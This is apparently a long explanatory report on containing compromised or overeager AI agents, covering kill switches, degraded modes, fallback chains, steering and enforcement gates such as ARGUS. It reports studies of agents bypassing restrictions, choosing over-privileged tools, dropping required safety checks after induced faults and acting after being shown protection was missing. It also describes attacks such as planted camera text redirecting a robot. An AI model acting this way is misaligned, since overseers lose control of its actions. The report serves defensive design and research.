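On 3 November, the security company CrowdStrike announced an AI Kill Switch for Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring AI agents. CrowdStrike claims that an administrator can use the switch to terminate an agent, stop it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network. The system records each of these actions in an audit trail.

The announcement promises to terminate an agent "where it runs", but also says the switch stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the computer that runs the agent. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports more narrowly that the switch can block an agent's access to its models through a gateway, while controls for endpoints, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers are still in development. In a blog post, CrowdStrike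 (2026) likewise emphasises control over model access and calls the switch a foundation for wider containment.

| Control | Status in early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Block the agent's access to its models | Available, according to CrowdStrike and EconoTimes |
| Keep the agent from restarting on chosen computers | Part of the launch, according to CrowdStrike |
| Cut the agent's access to the company network | Part of the launch, according to CrowdStrike |
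| Terminate the program on its own computer | Planned |
| Coordinated control of cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers | Planned |

At the invoice company, the first control would stop a compromised Payments agent from making new decisions, but it would not stop a thief with a copy of the payment key. The block on restarting covers only the computers an administrator selects, so a copy of the agent elsewhere could still run. A person also has to trigger the switch, so it works only as fast as that person decides. The company would still need its own automatic breaker at the payment gateway.

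Other products cut off less at once. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists one from Straiker that can suspend a single agent or revoke its access to particular tools and data, and one from JetStream Security that disables individual agents without disrupting others. Trust3 AI sells a switch that can also trip automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. Automatic triggering saves the time needed to make a decision, but it is only as reliable as the score. This information comes from product descriptions rather than test results.

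The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reports that Microsoft has announced tools, including Agent 365 and Project Perception, for continuously assessing what agents are doing, what they can access and whether they are still trustworthy. A company could use these assessments to reduce an agent's permissions gradually without stopping it, for instance by lowering the Payments agent's limit from 5,000 to 500 euros while staff investigated. At the full rate, wrongly keeping the agent running would then cost 10,000 euros a minute instead of 100,000. The permissions would still have to change at an enforcement point, and connections already open would have to follow the new limit.

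### The dispute over a single kill switch

Politicians are considering a switch that stops everything. IT Brew reports that US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button", and California's governor has told an expert panel to consider a kill switch.

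Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, gave IT Brew the basic argument for a shutdown switch: "The whole point is you should be able to turn something off." He added that this isn't easy to do. In the Hugging Face incident, defenders could have stopped every agent in the test without knowing which ones were at fault. To stop only the agents at fault, they would have needed an accurate list, and the falsified records might have misled them.

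The main objection to a full stop is that it also halts useful work. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the data company ThoughtSpot, argues that shutting down the thousands of connected models, agents and outside services that large organisations run could do more damage than the incident. The author would rather revoke one agent's credentials, keys and access to a particular database, and keep an up-to-date map of what depends on what.

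The article also argues that no emergency shutdown would have prevented two of this year's incidents, including one in which Anthropic's models reached real systems because someone had misconfigured a test environment. That is probably true, but it isn't a strong argument against a shutdown switch, which is meant to end incidents that prevention has missed and can still reduce the damage from a misconfigured test.

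Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, raises a different objection. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he compares a kill switch to a brake, which "doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks the harder parts are knowing which agent to stop, doing so in time, and proving afterwards what it did.

The problem he raises, identifying the agent, matters more for targeted revocation than for a full stop. The company must know where the attacker is to revoke the right credential, but it can stop all four agents knowing only that something is seriously wrong. A mistaken full stop disrupts more than a mistaken revocation, so there is good reason to have both.

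Part of the disagreement is about scale. The UK government rejected a proposed kill-switch amendment to a cybersecurity bill, arguing that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible" today and compared it to shutting down the whole internet. Neither objection applies to a company stopping four of its own agents, and Rebholz advises companies to control the agents they can. Several participants in this debate also sell a version of what they recommend. CrowdStrike, for example, sells the switch, and Rebholz's company helps customers see what their agents are doing.

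IT Brew asks whether the software vendor or the customer's head of IT should be allowed to use the switch. At the invoice company, the vendor might be able to stop a model but have no access to the payment gateway, while the night-shift employee who sees the alarm might have no authority to stop anything. The company should name someone for every hour of the day and make sure that no agent can disable the switch.

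It could also set a deadline for moving from a narrow cut to a full stop. The payment breaker would trip automatically, and staff would then have ten minutes to find the compromised agent or key and revoke it. If they couldn't show by then that they had found the right one, software would stop all four agents. Those ten minutes would cost little money because payments would already be blocked, but an attacker might still be copying supplier records. The right deadline depends on what the first cut leaves running.

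## What should keep running after the cut?

After the payment breaker trips, emails still arrive at the invoice company, invoices still fall due, and investigators need the logs. If the company stops all four agents, staff have to process 1,000 invoices a day by hand, but if it leaves too much running, the attacker can continue the attack elsewhere in the system. The company can make most of these decisions in advance by designing a few degraded modes and listing what each agent may do in each.

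### Which functions have to survive?

A useful starting point is how long the company could manage without each function.

| Function | Longest tolerable stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment gateway, breakers, logs and alerts | None | Staff need them to contain and investigate the attack |
| Opening suppliers' emails | One day | Staff can read the urgent ones themselves |
| Paying invoices | Three days | Most suppliers allow 30 days, but some invoices are always nearly due |
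| Changing supplier records | One week | Few suppliers change their details in any week |

A finance department drawing up this list might well forget the controls in the first row, because they don't process invoices. Payments, the most dangerous function in the table, can wait for three days, so the company doesn't have to keep them going regardless of the risk. AWS advises giving every critical dependency a fallback that starts automatically, which for payments can be a queue.

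### A four-step ladder

The company can arrange its modes as a ladder, with normal operation at the top.

| Action | Normal | Payments approved | Payments held | Mail by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader opens emails | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planner queues invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only those that staff enter |
| Records agent reads supplier records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records agent changes supplier records | Yes | Yes | No | No |
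| Payments agent sends payments | Yes, within the caps | Only with a person's approval | No | No |

The company might move to "payments approved" when a detector flags unusual messages but no agent has broken a fixed rule. If the payment breaker trips, the system goes straight to "payments held". "Mail by hand" is for attacks that seem to have come in by email. A full stop of all four agents is the step below the lowest of these levels.

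Each step down should only remove authority. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which proposes an architecture for running many agents under common controls, sets a similar rule for delegation. When one agent passes a task to another, the recipient's permissions and scope must be subsets of the sender's. The recipient's budget can't exceed what the sender has left, and its authority can't outlast the sender's.

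The same rule applies to modes. If P₀ is the set of actions the system permits in normal operation, P₃ is the set for "mail by hand", and P₁ and P₂ are the sets for the modes in between, then P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀. Adding a condition also shrinks a set, since every payment that needs a person's approval in the second mode is one the Payments agent could send without it in the first.

Budgets also have to carry over when the mode changes. If the agents have already sent 20,000 of the day's 25,000 euros to new accounts when the system moves to "payments approved", the new mode should start with 5,000 euros left. Resetting the budget to 25,000 would give an attacker who could force a change of mode a new allowance each time.

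Two problems can also occur at once. If staff discover during "payments approved" mode that a thief has copied the Records agent's key, they need to cut off that agent without stopping the others. The gateway can then permit only actions that are on both the list for the current mode and the list for a system without the Records agent. The result is the same whichever problem staff find first.

A workaround can easily break the subset rule. When the Reader stops, someone may suggest giving the Planner access to the mailbox so that invoices still get processed. The Planner would then have a permission it doesn't have in normal operation, and hidden instructions in emails would reach it directly. Staff who take over the mail should use their own accounts, set up beforehand, because the attacker may have a copy of the Reader's key.

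The ladder also depends on people having time to do the reviews. At three minutes per payment, approving a day's 1,000 payments takes 50 hours. Two people can approve 320 in an eight-hour day, so the backlog grows by 680 a day, and they should start with the invoices due soonest. Sharma and Shah suggest treating reviewers' availability and workload as resources to schedule, which is sensible because tired reviewers may start approving everything. Reviewers should also see the amount, the destination and the age of the bank account directly from the gateway, because a compromised Planner could write a falsely reassuring summary.

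### Who may move the system?

Any breaker at the gateway and any employee on duty should be able to move the system to a lower level of operation without approval, because a mistaken move down usually only delays some payments. Moving up should require two named employees, who raise the system one level at a time and only after checking that the attacker is gone. No agent should be able to approve a move up, and no timer should trigger one.

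This arrangement also prevents the system from switching rapidly between modes when a measurement hovers around a threshold. But it gives an attacker who wants to disrupt the company a reason to force the system into the lower steps, so those steps should require stronger evidence. An odd email might justify holding one invoice, while a series of forbidden payment requests would justify holding all payments. An agent that reports trouble could pause its own work and alert staff, but it shouldn't be able to stop other agents.

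Few organisations seem to automatically reduce what an agent can do. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In that survey, 11% reported automatic blocking when an agent exceeds its role, while 38% rely on human approval and 24% only keep a record.

The gateway also needs a rule for when it can't check which mode the system is in. Sharma and Shah insist that software must not take the loss of contact with a control service as permission to act without it, though they allow low-risk work to continue for a limited time under an earlier authorisation. At the invoice company, the gateway would block payments immediately, while the Reader could keep filing invoices for perhaps an hour.

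Sharma and Shah also name three degraded profiles (their term for degraded modes): fixed local rules when remote models are unavailable, fewer agent capabilities during an incident, and human review when confidence drops. The system records which profile is active so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation. AWS similarly recommends telling users about reduced capabilities. The company could tell suppliers that payments are running late without revealing which breaker tripped.

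Nobody has yet tested these profiles on a large scale. Sharma and Shah present their architecture as a proposal and list fault injection among the experiments still to be done. Engineers can check the subset rule just by comparing two lists, so it needs little experimental support. The confidence-based profile is more doubtful, because the paper deliberately leaves open how to calculate a trustworthy confidence score.

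### Fallback chains

A fallback chain is an ordered list of substitutes for a tool that has failed. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* describes a chain that runs from the primary tool to a secondary one, then to a degraded mode, and finally to a person. AWS recommends keeping the order in a central tool registry so that engineers don't have to update every agent's code when the tools change.

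Suppose the invoice company's currency converter stops responding. The Records agent would try a second converter, then use yesterday's exchange rates, then ask an employee. If each converter works 99% of the time and they fail independently, at least one works 99.99% of the time (1 − 0.01 × 0.01). Sharma and Shah warn that this kind of calculation is too optimistic when the substitutes could fail for the same reason, such as a shared region or data source. An attacker who can disable the first converter may also have tampered with the second.

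A security breaker makes the fallback chain more dangerous, because an agent may treat a refusal as a failed tool. Suppose the company has a backup connection to a second bank. The payment breaker trips and returns an error, so the Payments agent tries the next tool on its list, sending the same false payment through the backup. The gateway must therefore return different codes for "unavailable" and "refused", and only "unavailable" should start the fallback chain. Both bank connections should also pass through the same gateway and count towards the same limits, in case the agent ignores the code. Sharma and Shah make an equivalent distinction in their list of control actions, where an inadequate provider leads to a fallback and an unauthorised action leads to termination.

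Rarely used fallbacks can also hide faults, which is an argument against having them at all. If the second converter works well, staff may not notice for weeks that the first is broken. The backup can also break, and because nobody is using it, the company would only find out during an emergency. Suppose the company updates its software every week and each update has a 1% chance of breaking the backup. After a year without use, the chance that at least one update has broken it is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%.

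The company could use the backup every day by sending one currency conversion in 20 to the second converter and comparing its answers with those of the first. This costs a little more, but staff would soon notice a fault in either one. Some backups aren't worth that effort. A second bank connection adds another route for stolen money, and the company can already wait three days to pay. Holding payments in a queue is safer, and the company already uses the queue every night when the bank is closed.

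### A simple controller in reserve

Some actions can't wait in a queue. A moving vehicle, for example, still needs steering after its main controller becomes untrustworthy. The Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, verified one. The simple controller can override unsafe actions at runtime, so engineers don't have to understand everything the complex one might do.

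The monitor has to trigger the handover while the simple controller can still prevent an accident, so it can't wait until the robot is clearly about to crash. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes half a second to hand over control and then brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. It travels 0.5 metres before braking and 1² / (2 × 0.5) = 1 metre while braking, so the handover must start at least 1.5 metres from an obstacle. At 2 metres per second, the distance is 5 metres.

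In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) propose a supervision layer for LLM agents based partly on Simplex. They gave several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four tasks with access to files and a programming tool. Some agents refused in writing to delete a patient's record and then tried to delete it anyway. Others found the right answer to a harmless accounting task but repeated the same calculation until they ran out of turns. The proposed layer compares what an agent declares with what it does, tracks the task's state, and can force the agent to stop.

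Yu and colleagues tested the layer by simulating it on recorded failures. It caught the violations they had observed and raised no false alarms on harmless cases, but only one of the four tasks was legitimate, so the lack of false alarms is weak evidence. A simulation on recordings also can't show what a live agent would do after an intervention. Forcing an agent to stop is only part of Simplex, which also has a simple controller that keeps operating the system.

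At the invoice company, the simple controller could be an ordinary program that pays only invoices staff approved before the attack, to accounts at least 30 days old. This might be useful to a company that couldn't hold payments for three days. The program would also need to run in normal operation, under the same caps, so that switching to it during an attack didn't add any authority.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) uses a related separation for robots whose plans come from an LLM. An operator signs a mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions and objects, the area and the time. One gate checks each proposed action against the mission, and another checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if the action passes both checks.

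The example of a hospital robot carrying medicine to Nurse Station 101 shows most clearly why two gates are needed. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that says to deliver everything to Station 103. The new route is safe, so the safety gate allows it. The mission gate blocks the change because text from a camera isn't allowed to change the destination.

Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 attack trials with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. The models followed the attacker's change of mission in 109 trials, or 45%, and the mission gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The gate also blocked 11 other attacks that the researchers constructed by hand. The perfect score is less surprising because the gate compares each action with a fixed list and doesn't have to recognise an attack. The researchers call the results preliminary and have not yet tested the system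 in a full robot simulator.

The 240 trials tested whether the gate rejects unauthorised actions, but not what a robot should do if the gate breaks. If the gate fails closed, it refuses every action, and the robot may stop somewhere unsafe. A practical design would add a short list of emergency actions that an operator has approved in advance, such as braking, lowering a load and parking in a marked spot. A simple controller would carry them out without input from the LLM. The list should not include finishing the delivery, because an attacker could then break the gate to get a doubtful delivery through.

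### When stopping is dangerous

A robot that freezes in a doorway can block an evacuation, and one that loses power while holding a heavy box may drop it. An attacker can also exploit a robot that stops too readily. Chepuri and Srivastava discuss earlier work on attacks that keep a robot stopped or distracted with a stream of false but plausible warnings. Engineers therefore have to define a safe stop for each machine, and staff should get an alert whenever a robot makes one.

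In a test case from *HASTE* (2026), which generates protective software for agents, the protected agent turns off two devices and leaves running a third, which reports that its task can't be interrupted. This is a single example chosen to show the method succeeding, but the principle is reasonable. The weak point is the status message, because an attacker who can edit it can make a compromised device claim that it can't be interrupted. The list of devices that must stay on should come from a source the devices can't change.

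Stopping software halfway through a task can also be dangerous. Suppose the Records agent is moving the company's 40,000 supplier records to a new database, and a breaker stops it after 25,000. For some suppliers, the new database now has their current bank details while the old database has outdated ones. If the Payments agent then reads from the old database, the company could pay accounts that suppliers have closed, even if the attacker never changed a record.

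Engineers can reduce this risk by dividing the work into batches that either finish completely or leave no changes. With 400 batches of 100 records, a breaker could let the current batch finish and block the next one. If each batch took six seconds, this would delay the stop by at most six seconds. But an attacker who controlled the agent could corrupt up to 100 more records in that time, so the breaker should instead cancel the batch and undo its changes if the database allows it. The Payments agent should stay blocked until staff have decided which database to use.

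Payments don't need this kind of grace period, because each one is a separate transaction. The gateway can refuse the next payment immediately without leaving the previous one unfinished.

### Steering an agent to a safe alternative

Even when stopping an agent is safe, it wastes useful work. Steering is meant to avoid this. A checker blocks the unsafe action but lets the agent continue, usually giving the agent a reason for the refusal or a suggested alternative.

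In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a second model classifies each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If it blocks an action, it sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same point in the task. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a similar system that can ask an agent to revise its plan before using a tool. Each check requires running a 9-billion-parameter model, which slows the agent down.

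ETN, a Finnish technology news site, reports on an experiment by the security company Check Point in which offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking the dangerous actions. The agents also completed their tasks almost as often as they did with no security controls. ETN gives no figures, and it notes that this was a research experiment rather than a test of a commercial product. The result is encouraging, but it isn't enough to estimate how much work the invoice company would save.

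*ToolSafe* (2026) found that agents completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks under a competing system that ended the whole run when it detected prompt injection. Returning feedback to the agent reduced successful attacks and preserved more useful work.

Some of the same benefit may come from a checker that raises fewer false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested protective systems on agents that plan physical tasks. The agent completed 64.77% of safe tasks with no protection and 63.76% with a system that had a false-alarm rate of 3.36%. The agent generally completed more safe tasks when the system interfered with them less. A company whose checker rarely blocks harmless actions would gain less from steering.

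Sellers of steering tools also argue that a plain refusal can make an agent behave worse. Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) reports the company's claims that blocking alone "can escalate risky behavior" and that its own product gets an agent to the right outcome on the first retry. The announcement includes no test results for either claim.

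Check Point plausibly warns that an agent may respond to an obstacle by using a forbidden tool, deleting files or taking data from unauthorised sources, even when no attacker is involved. ETN gives the Hugging Face incident as an example. The agents in that incident did get around their restrictions, but it provides no comparison between plain refusals and steering.

Check Point recommends steering mainly for overeager agents, which it considers much more common than hijacked ones. According to ETN, the company thinks a hijacked agent should be stopped immediately and automatically. That distinction makes sense, since an overeager Records agent that tries to download the whole supplier database may need only one bank account number. If the gateway offers a way to look up that number, the agent can finish its task without the download.

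An attacker who wants the whole database has no interest in that alternative, and the explanation may even help them. If the gateway replies that payments above 1,000 euros need approval, the attacker learns to ask for 999. Steering also leaves the agent with its credentials and its links to other agents, and a thief using a stolen key can ignore the advice. Steering and plain blocking prevented attacks about equally well in Check Point's experiment, presumably because the unsafe actions were still blocked under steering.

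Every retry also gives the attacker another chance, so the company should limit retries. If a checker wrongly allows 2% of harmful actions and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 18% over ten attempts and 6% over three.

The gateway can't distinguish an overeager agent from a hijacked one when a request arrives, so the company should base the response on the action requested. If the Records agent asks for too many records, the gateway can refuse, suggest a narrower search and cut the agent off after the third refusal. The gateway's replies should come from a fixed list that doesn't reveal any thresholds. A request that would take payments to new accounts over the daily limit should trip the breaker at once, with no suggestion of what to try instead.

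## Why can access controls weaken when parts of the system fail?

The check that refuses a payment is software, and it can fail like any other part of the system. If it fails in a way that lets requests through, attackers benefit, and they may be able to cause the failure themselves.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protecting stored information, two of which apply directly to failures.

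The first is fail-safe defaults, under which nobody has access unless a rule grants it. If a rule that should grant access is missing, the system refuses a legitimate user, who complains, so engineers soon find the fault. If the system instead lists what to refuse, a missing rule lets someone in, and nobody may notice. Suppose half of the payment gateway's list fails to load. If it is a list of accounts the gateway may pay, unpaid suppliers will call. If it is a list of blocked accounts, the gateway can now pay some thieves' accounts, with no obvious sign of a fault.

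The second principle is complete mediation, which requires the system to check authority for every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder say this applies during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They are also skeptical of designs that save time by storing the result of an earlier check, because the system then has to update every stored result whenever someone's authority changes.

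They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Agent systems can violate them in at least four ways when something fails: a check fails open and allows the request, a stored permission still works after it has been revoked, a substitute tool has broader permissions than the one it replaces, or the agent makes a new plan that leaves out the check.

### Checks that fail open or go out of date

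Some security products fail open by design. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a proxy that sits in front of a web application, checks the application's database to see who owns the requested item, and refuses requests from people with no right to it. In the main tests on six applications, the version that combines fixed rules with an LLM blocked every attack. It also let through all 1,732 harmless requests in a separate test.

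However, when the proxy uses only fixed rules, it allows requests to any address it has no rule for. Ndebugre chose this default to avoid breaking unknown but harmless functions. Operators can make the proxy refuse such requests instead, but it will then mistakenly refuse some requests until it has a complete list of addresses. In an early test, an oddly written address didn't match the rule for a page, so the proxy treated the page as public. Ndebugre fixed this by converting addresses to a standard form before checking them.

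A check can also weaken while it keeps running. If BACGUARD can't read the database, it can still verify who sent a request, but it needs another source to find out who owns the item. Staff who see the proxy running and refusing some requests may assume it is working normally. The invoice company's gateway would have the same problem if it could verify the Payments agent's key but not look up the age of the destination account. The safest rule is to treat an account of unknown age as new, so the 25,000-euro daily limit applies to it.

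Remembered permissions keep a system running through short outages, but they can also let a revoked agent keep acting. Suppose the gateway accepts a remembered permission for up to ten minutes when it can't reach the registry of agents' identities. It loses contact at 9:09, and staff revoke the Payments agent's identity at 9:10. The gateway keeps accepting the agent's payments until 9:19, so without a cap an attacker could take 900,000 euros after the revocation. A 30-second limit would prevent this, but any longer outage would stop all payments. An attacker who knew about the ten-minute rule would also have a reason to cut the connection to the registry.

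### Substitute tools with wider rights

An agent can use more power than it needs without breaking any access rule. The Records agent might be authorised to change a supplier's address through either the normal form, which validates the entry and logs the change, or an administrator's tool, which writes straight to the database. If the form returns an error, the agent may switch to the administrator's tool, and the access control will allow it.

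Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to measure how often agents do this. Each of its 544 simulated tasks has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which can complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a failed connection, and the agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones.

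Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B did so most often, in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The tendency grew as failures accumulated. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five tasks, in 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. Across most models, agents were most likely to choose tools that gave them an administrator's authority or skipped a validation step.

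Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models and showed that this count is too lenient. Every ordinary tool works on the second call, so an agent never needs a powerful one, even after all three ordinary tools have failed once. Counting every use of a powerful tool gives much higher figures for some models:

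| Model | Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool | Finished without one, given an instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

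Models use powerful tools prematurely mostly because other tools fail, at least in the case of the two small Qwen models that Parkinson and colleagues also tested without tool errors. These models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks when every tool worked, and used one prematurely in 56.6% and 63.4% of tasks when there were errors.

In most tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors, then stopped and reported the problem. This kept its privileges low, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks where a second attempt would have been enough.

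The last column of the table shows the effect of telling the agent to prefer the least powerful tool and labelling each tool with its privilege level. Labels alone mostly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. Adding the instruction to the labels increased the share of tasks finished without a powerful tool on seven of the eight models, but for five models that share stayed below a third under every arrangement tested.

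General safety training does not reliably prevent premature use of powerful tools either. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut Ministral-8B's score on a benchmark of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's premature use of powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. On a Qwen model, premature use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at premature use worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

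Both studies used simulated tools and no attacker, so they measured how agents tend to behave, not the resulting damage. An attacker who can make the ordinary form fail could exploit that tendency. The invoice company can remove the agent's access to the administrator's tool instead of relying on the agent's preferences. It should do this in normal operation too, because an agent is most likely to use the tool in the first minutes of a failure, before anyone has changed the mode.

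### Agents that plan around a missing check

The failed component may be a safeguard. Suppose the Planner must get a fraud check for each invoice before it asks for payment, and the fraud-checking service goes down. The Planner is still tasked with paying the invoice and may find another way to do so. If the new plan omits the fraud check and nothing replaces it, the system has made a security downgrade, which is a change of workflow after a failure that drops a protection the original workflow required.

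In the November 2026 preprint *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues tested how often agents do this. They assumed an attacker who can make a protective service fail for a while, for example by using up capacity it shares with other programs. This attacker can't change the agent's instructions or tools, and can't carry out the dangerous action directly. A filter for malicious text would therefore find nothing.

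#### The fault-injection experiment

Ma and colleagues tested seven models on 12 kinds of task, four each involving file changes, file uploads and database queries. The agent had to take a protective step in each task, which was saving a copy of a file before changing it, scanning a file and confirming authorisation before uploading it, or validating its access before querying a database. The researchers ran the tasks with no faults, with faults injected at random, and with faults aimed at the protective service. They judged each run by what happened to the files, uploads and queries, and ignored the agents' reports.

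Of 756 runs, 747 ended normally:

| Condition | Runs | Lost protection for any reason | Lost protection after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 84 (33.5%) | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 92 (37.2%) | 9 (3.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 249 | 123 (49.4%) | 41 (16.5%) |

Targeted faults led to 41 downgrades, and random faults led to nine. Part of the difference is due to random faults hitting the protective service less often, so the counts don't show that agents react worse to a targeted fault.

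The first row is at least as worrying as the others, because the agent skipped the required protection in a third of the runs without any fault. Subtracting the 41 downgrades from the 123 losses under targeted faults leaves 82, or 33% of those runs, almost the same share as without faults. The faults therefore seem to have added a new problem to an existing one. A company that tested its agents only by introducing faults would miss the existing problem, which is the larger of the two.

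In 39 of the 50 downgrades, the agent still completed the task. Saltzer and Schroeder's point about unnoticed mistakes also applies here, because a user who receives the expected result has no reason to ask whether a scan ran. A monitor that measures only completed tasks would count these runs as successful recoveries.

#### Differences between models

Targeted faults increased the rate of lost protection by 58.3 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 27.8 for GPT-4o mini and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with runs without faults. The other four models showed no clear increase. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs. GPT-4.1 mini had no downgrades after a fault, but only because it rarely used the protection. It acted without protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs and never completed a task with it in place.

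Under targeted faults, agents dropped the protection in 9.5% of runs on file tasks, 17.9% on uploads and 22.2% on database queries. Each of the 12 tasks had only about 21 runs in this condition, so comparisons between individual tasks are unreliable.

#### Telling the agent about the failure

In a second experiment with four models and 1,296 runs, Ma and colleagues tested whether giving the agent clearer information would remedy this. They varied how often the protective service failed and what the agent learned about it.

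The wording of the service's report made little difference. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported an explicit failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result, and 48 of 142 when the status was unknown. Repeated failures affected some models more than others. As the number of injected failures increased from one to three, downgrades rose from 7 to 20 out of 36 runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro but fell from 13 to 11 for Qwen Plus.

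The researchers also gave agents digitally signed evidence of whether the protection had worked and a tool to verify the signature. When the status was unknown, this reduced DeepSeek Flash's downgrades from six of 36 runs to none. The evidence didn't help GPT-4o mini, which downgraded in 12 of 36 runs without it and 13 of 34 with it. In 68 runs across the experiment, agents went ahead with an unprotected action after the verification tool had correctly shown them that the protection was missing.

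Those 68 runs are strong evidence against leaving the decision to the agent, because the agents had received accurate information and no attacker was telling them to ignore it. DeepSeek Flash's six downgrades also show that its perfect record in the first experiment guarantees little.

### ARGUS

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy called ARGUS, which enforces the protections in software outside the model. The agent can change its plan freely, but it can't change the conditions that must be met before a sensitive action takes effect. ARGUS works in three stages.

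#### Obligations attached to effects

People first write a contract that lists the conditions for each kind of sensitive action. A file upload, for example, requires a successful scan and a valid authorisation. These obligations apply to the upload itself, whichever tool performs it. For a proposed action, ARGUS finds the obligations in the contract and works out which are still outstanding:

U = {o ∈ O : o has no valid evidence}

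Here O is the set of obligations for the action, and U is the subset still unmet. The action may proceed only if U is empty. When a protective service fails, its obligation stays in U. If the scanner breaks after the agent has obtained authorisation, the authorisation still counts and only the scan remains in U.

#### Evidence bound to the resource

A call to a protective tool may fail, so ARGUS accepts only a completed check or its own observation of the result. For a file change, it looks for a separate, identical copy of the original, regardless of which tool made the copy.

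Evidence for an upload applies to one user, one file, its exact contents and one destination. If the agent changes the file after the scan, the scan is no longer valid. At the invoice company, a fraud check for a 4,000-euro payment to one account would also become invalid if the Records agent changed the account number.

When the usual route fails, the agent can submit a new plan for validation. ARGUS tests file and upload plans step by step on copies of the relevant files and records. A plan that copies a file and then changes the copy passes, while one that changes the original before copying it fails, even though both use the same tools and produce a copy. For database queries, ARGUS checks each query's structure and required access without touching the real data. An approved plan gets an identifier that works only once, and only while the relevant files and permissions stay the same.

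#### A recheck at execution

Even after a plan is approved, ARGUS checks the obligations again immediately before each real action, using the current files and permissions. If something has changed since then, it rejects the plan. If a step fails halfway through, it stops the remaining steps and reports what the agent has already done. Ordinary tool calls go through the same check, so an agent can't avoid it by skipping the planning stage.

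Rechecking access during recovery applies the principle of complete mediation, and it also catches remembered permissions that are out of date. In 448 scripted cases, a version of ARGUS that also looked up current permissions rejected every action that relied on outdated ones.

### Does enforcement stop useful work?

Ma and colleagues tested the approach in 864 further runs with four models and the same 12 tasks. In half of the runs, the first three calls to the main protective service failed. The researchers compared three arrangements: one had no enforcement, one blocked unprotected actions with a generic message, and one blocked them but also told the agent what was missing and how it could safely continue. The agent had the same alternative tools in all three.

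All 97 losses of protection occurred without enforcement, and none occurred in the 576 runs scheduled with it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly placed gate should produce zero losses. The result therefore confirms that the gate worked in these tests, but it provides little evidence about a larger system where some route might bypass the gate.

Without enforcement, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 of its tasks under faults, but kept the protection intact in only 19. With blocking alone, it completed nearly all of the tasks safely. The model was already able to find a safe route and only needed the unsafe one to be blocked.

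Other models needed more help:

| Model, with faults | Completed with blocking alone | Completed with blocking and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 of 35 (25.7%) | 21 of 33 (63.6%) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 28 of 36 (77.8%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |

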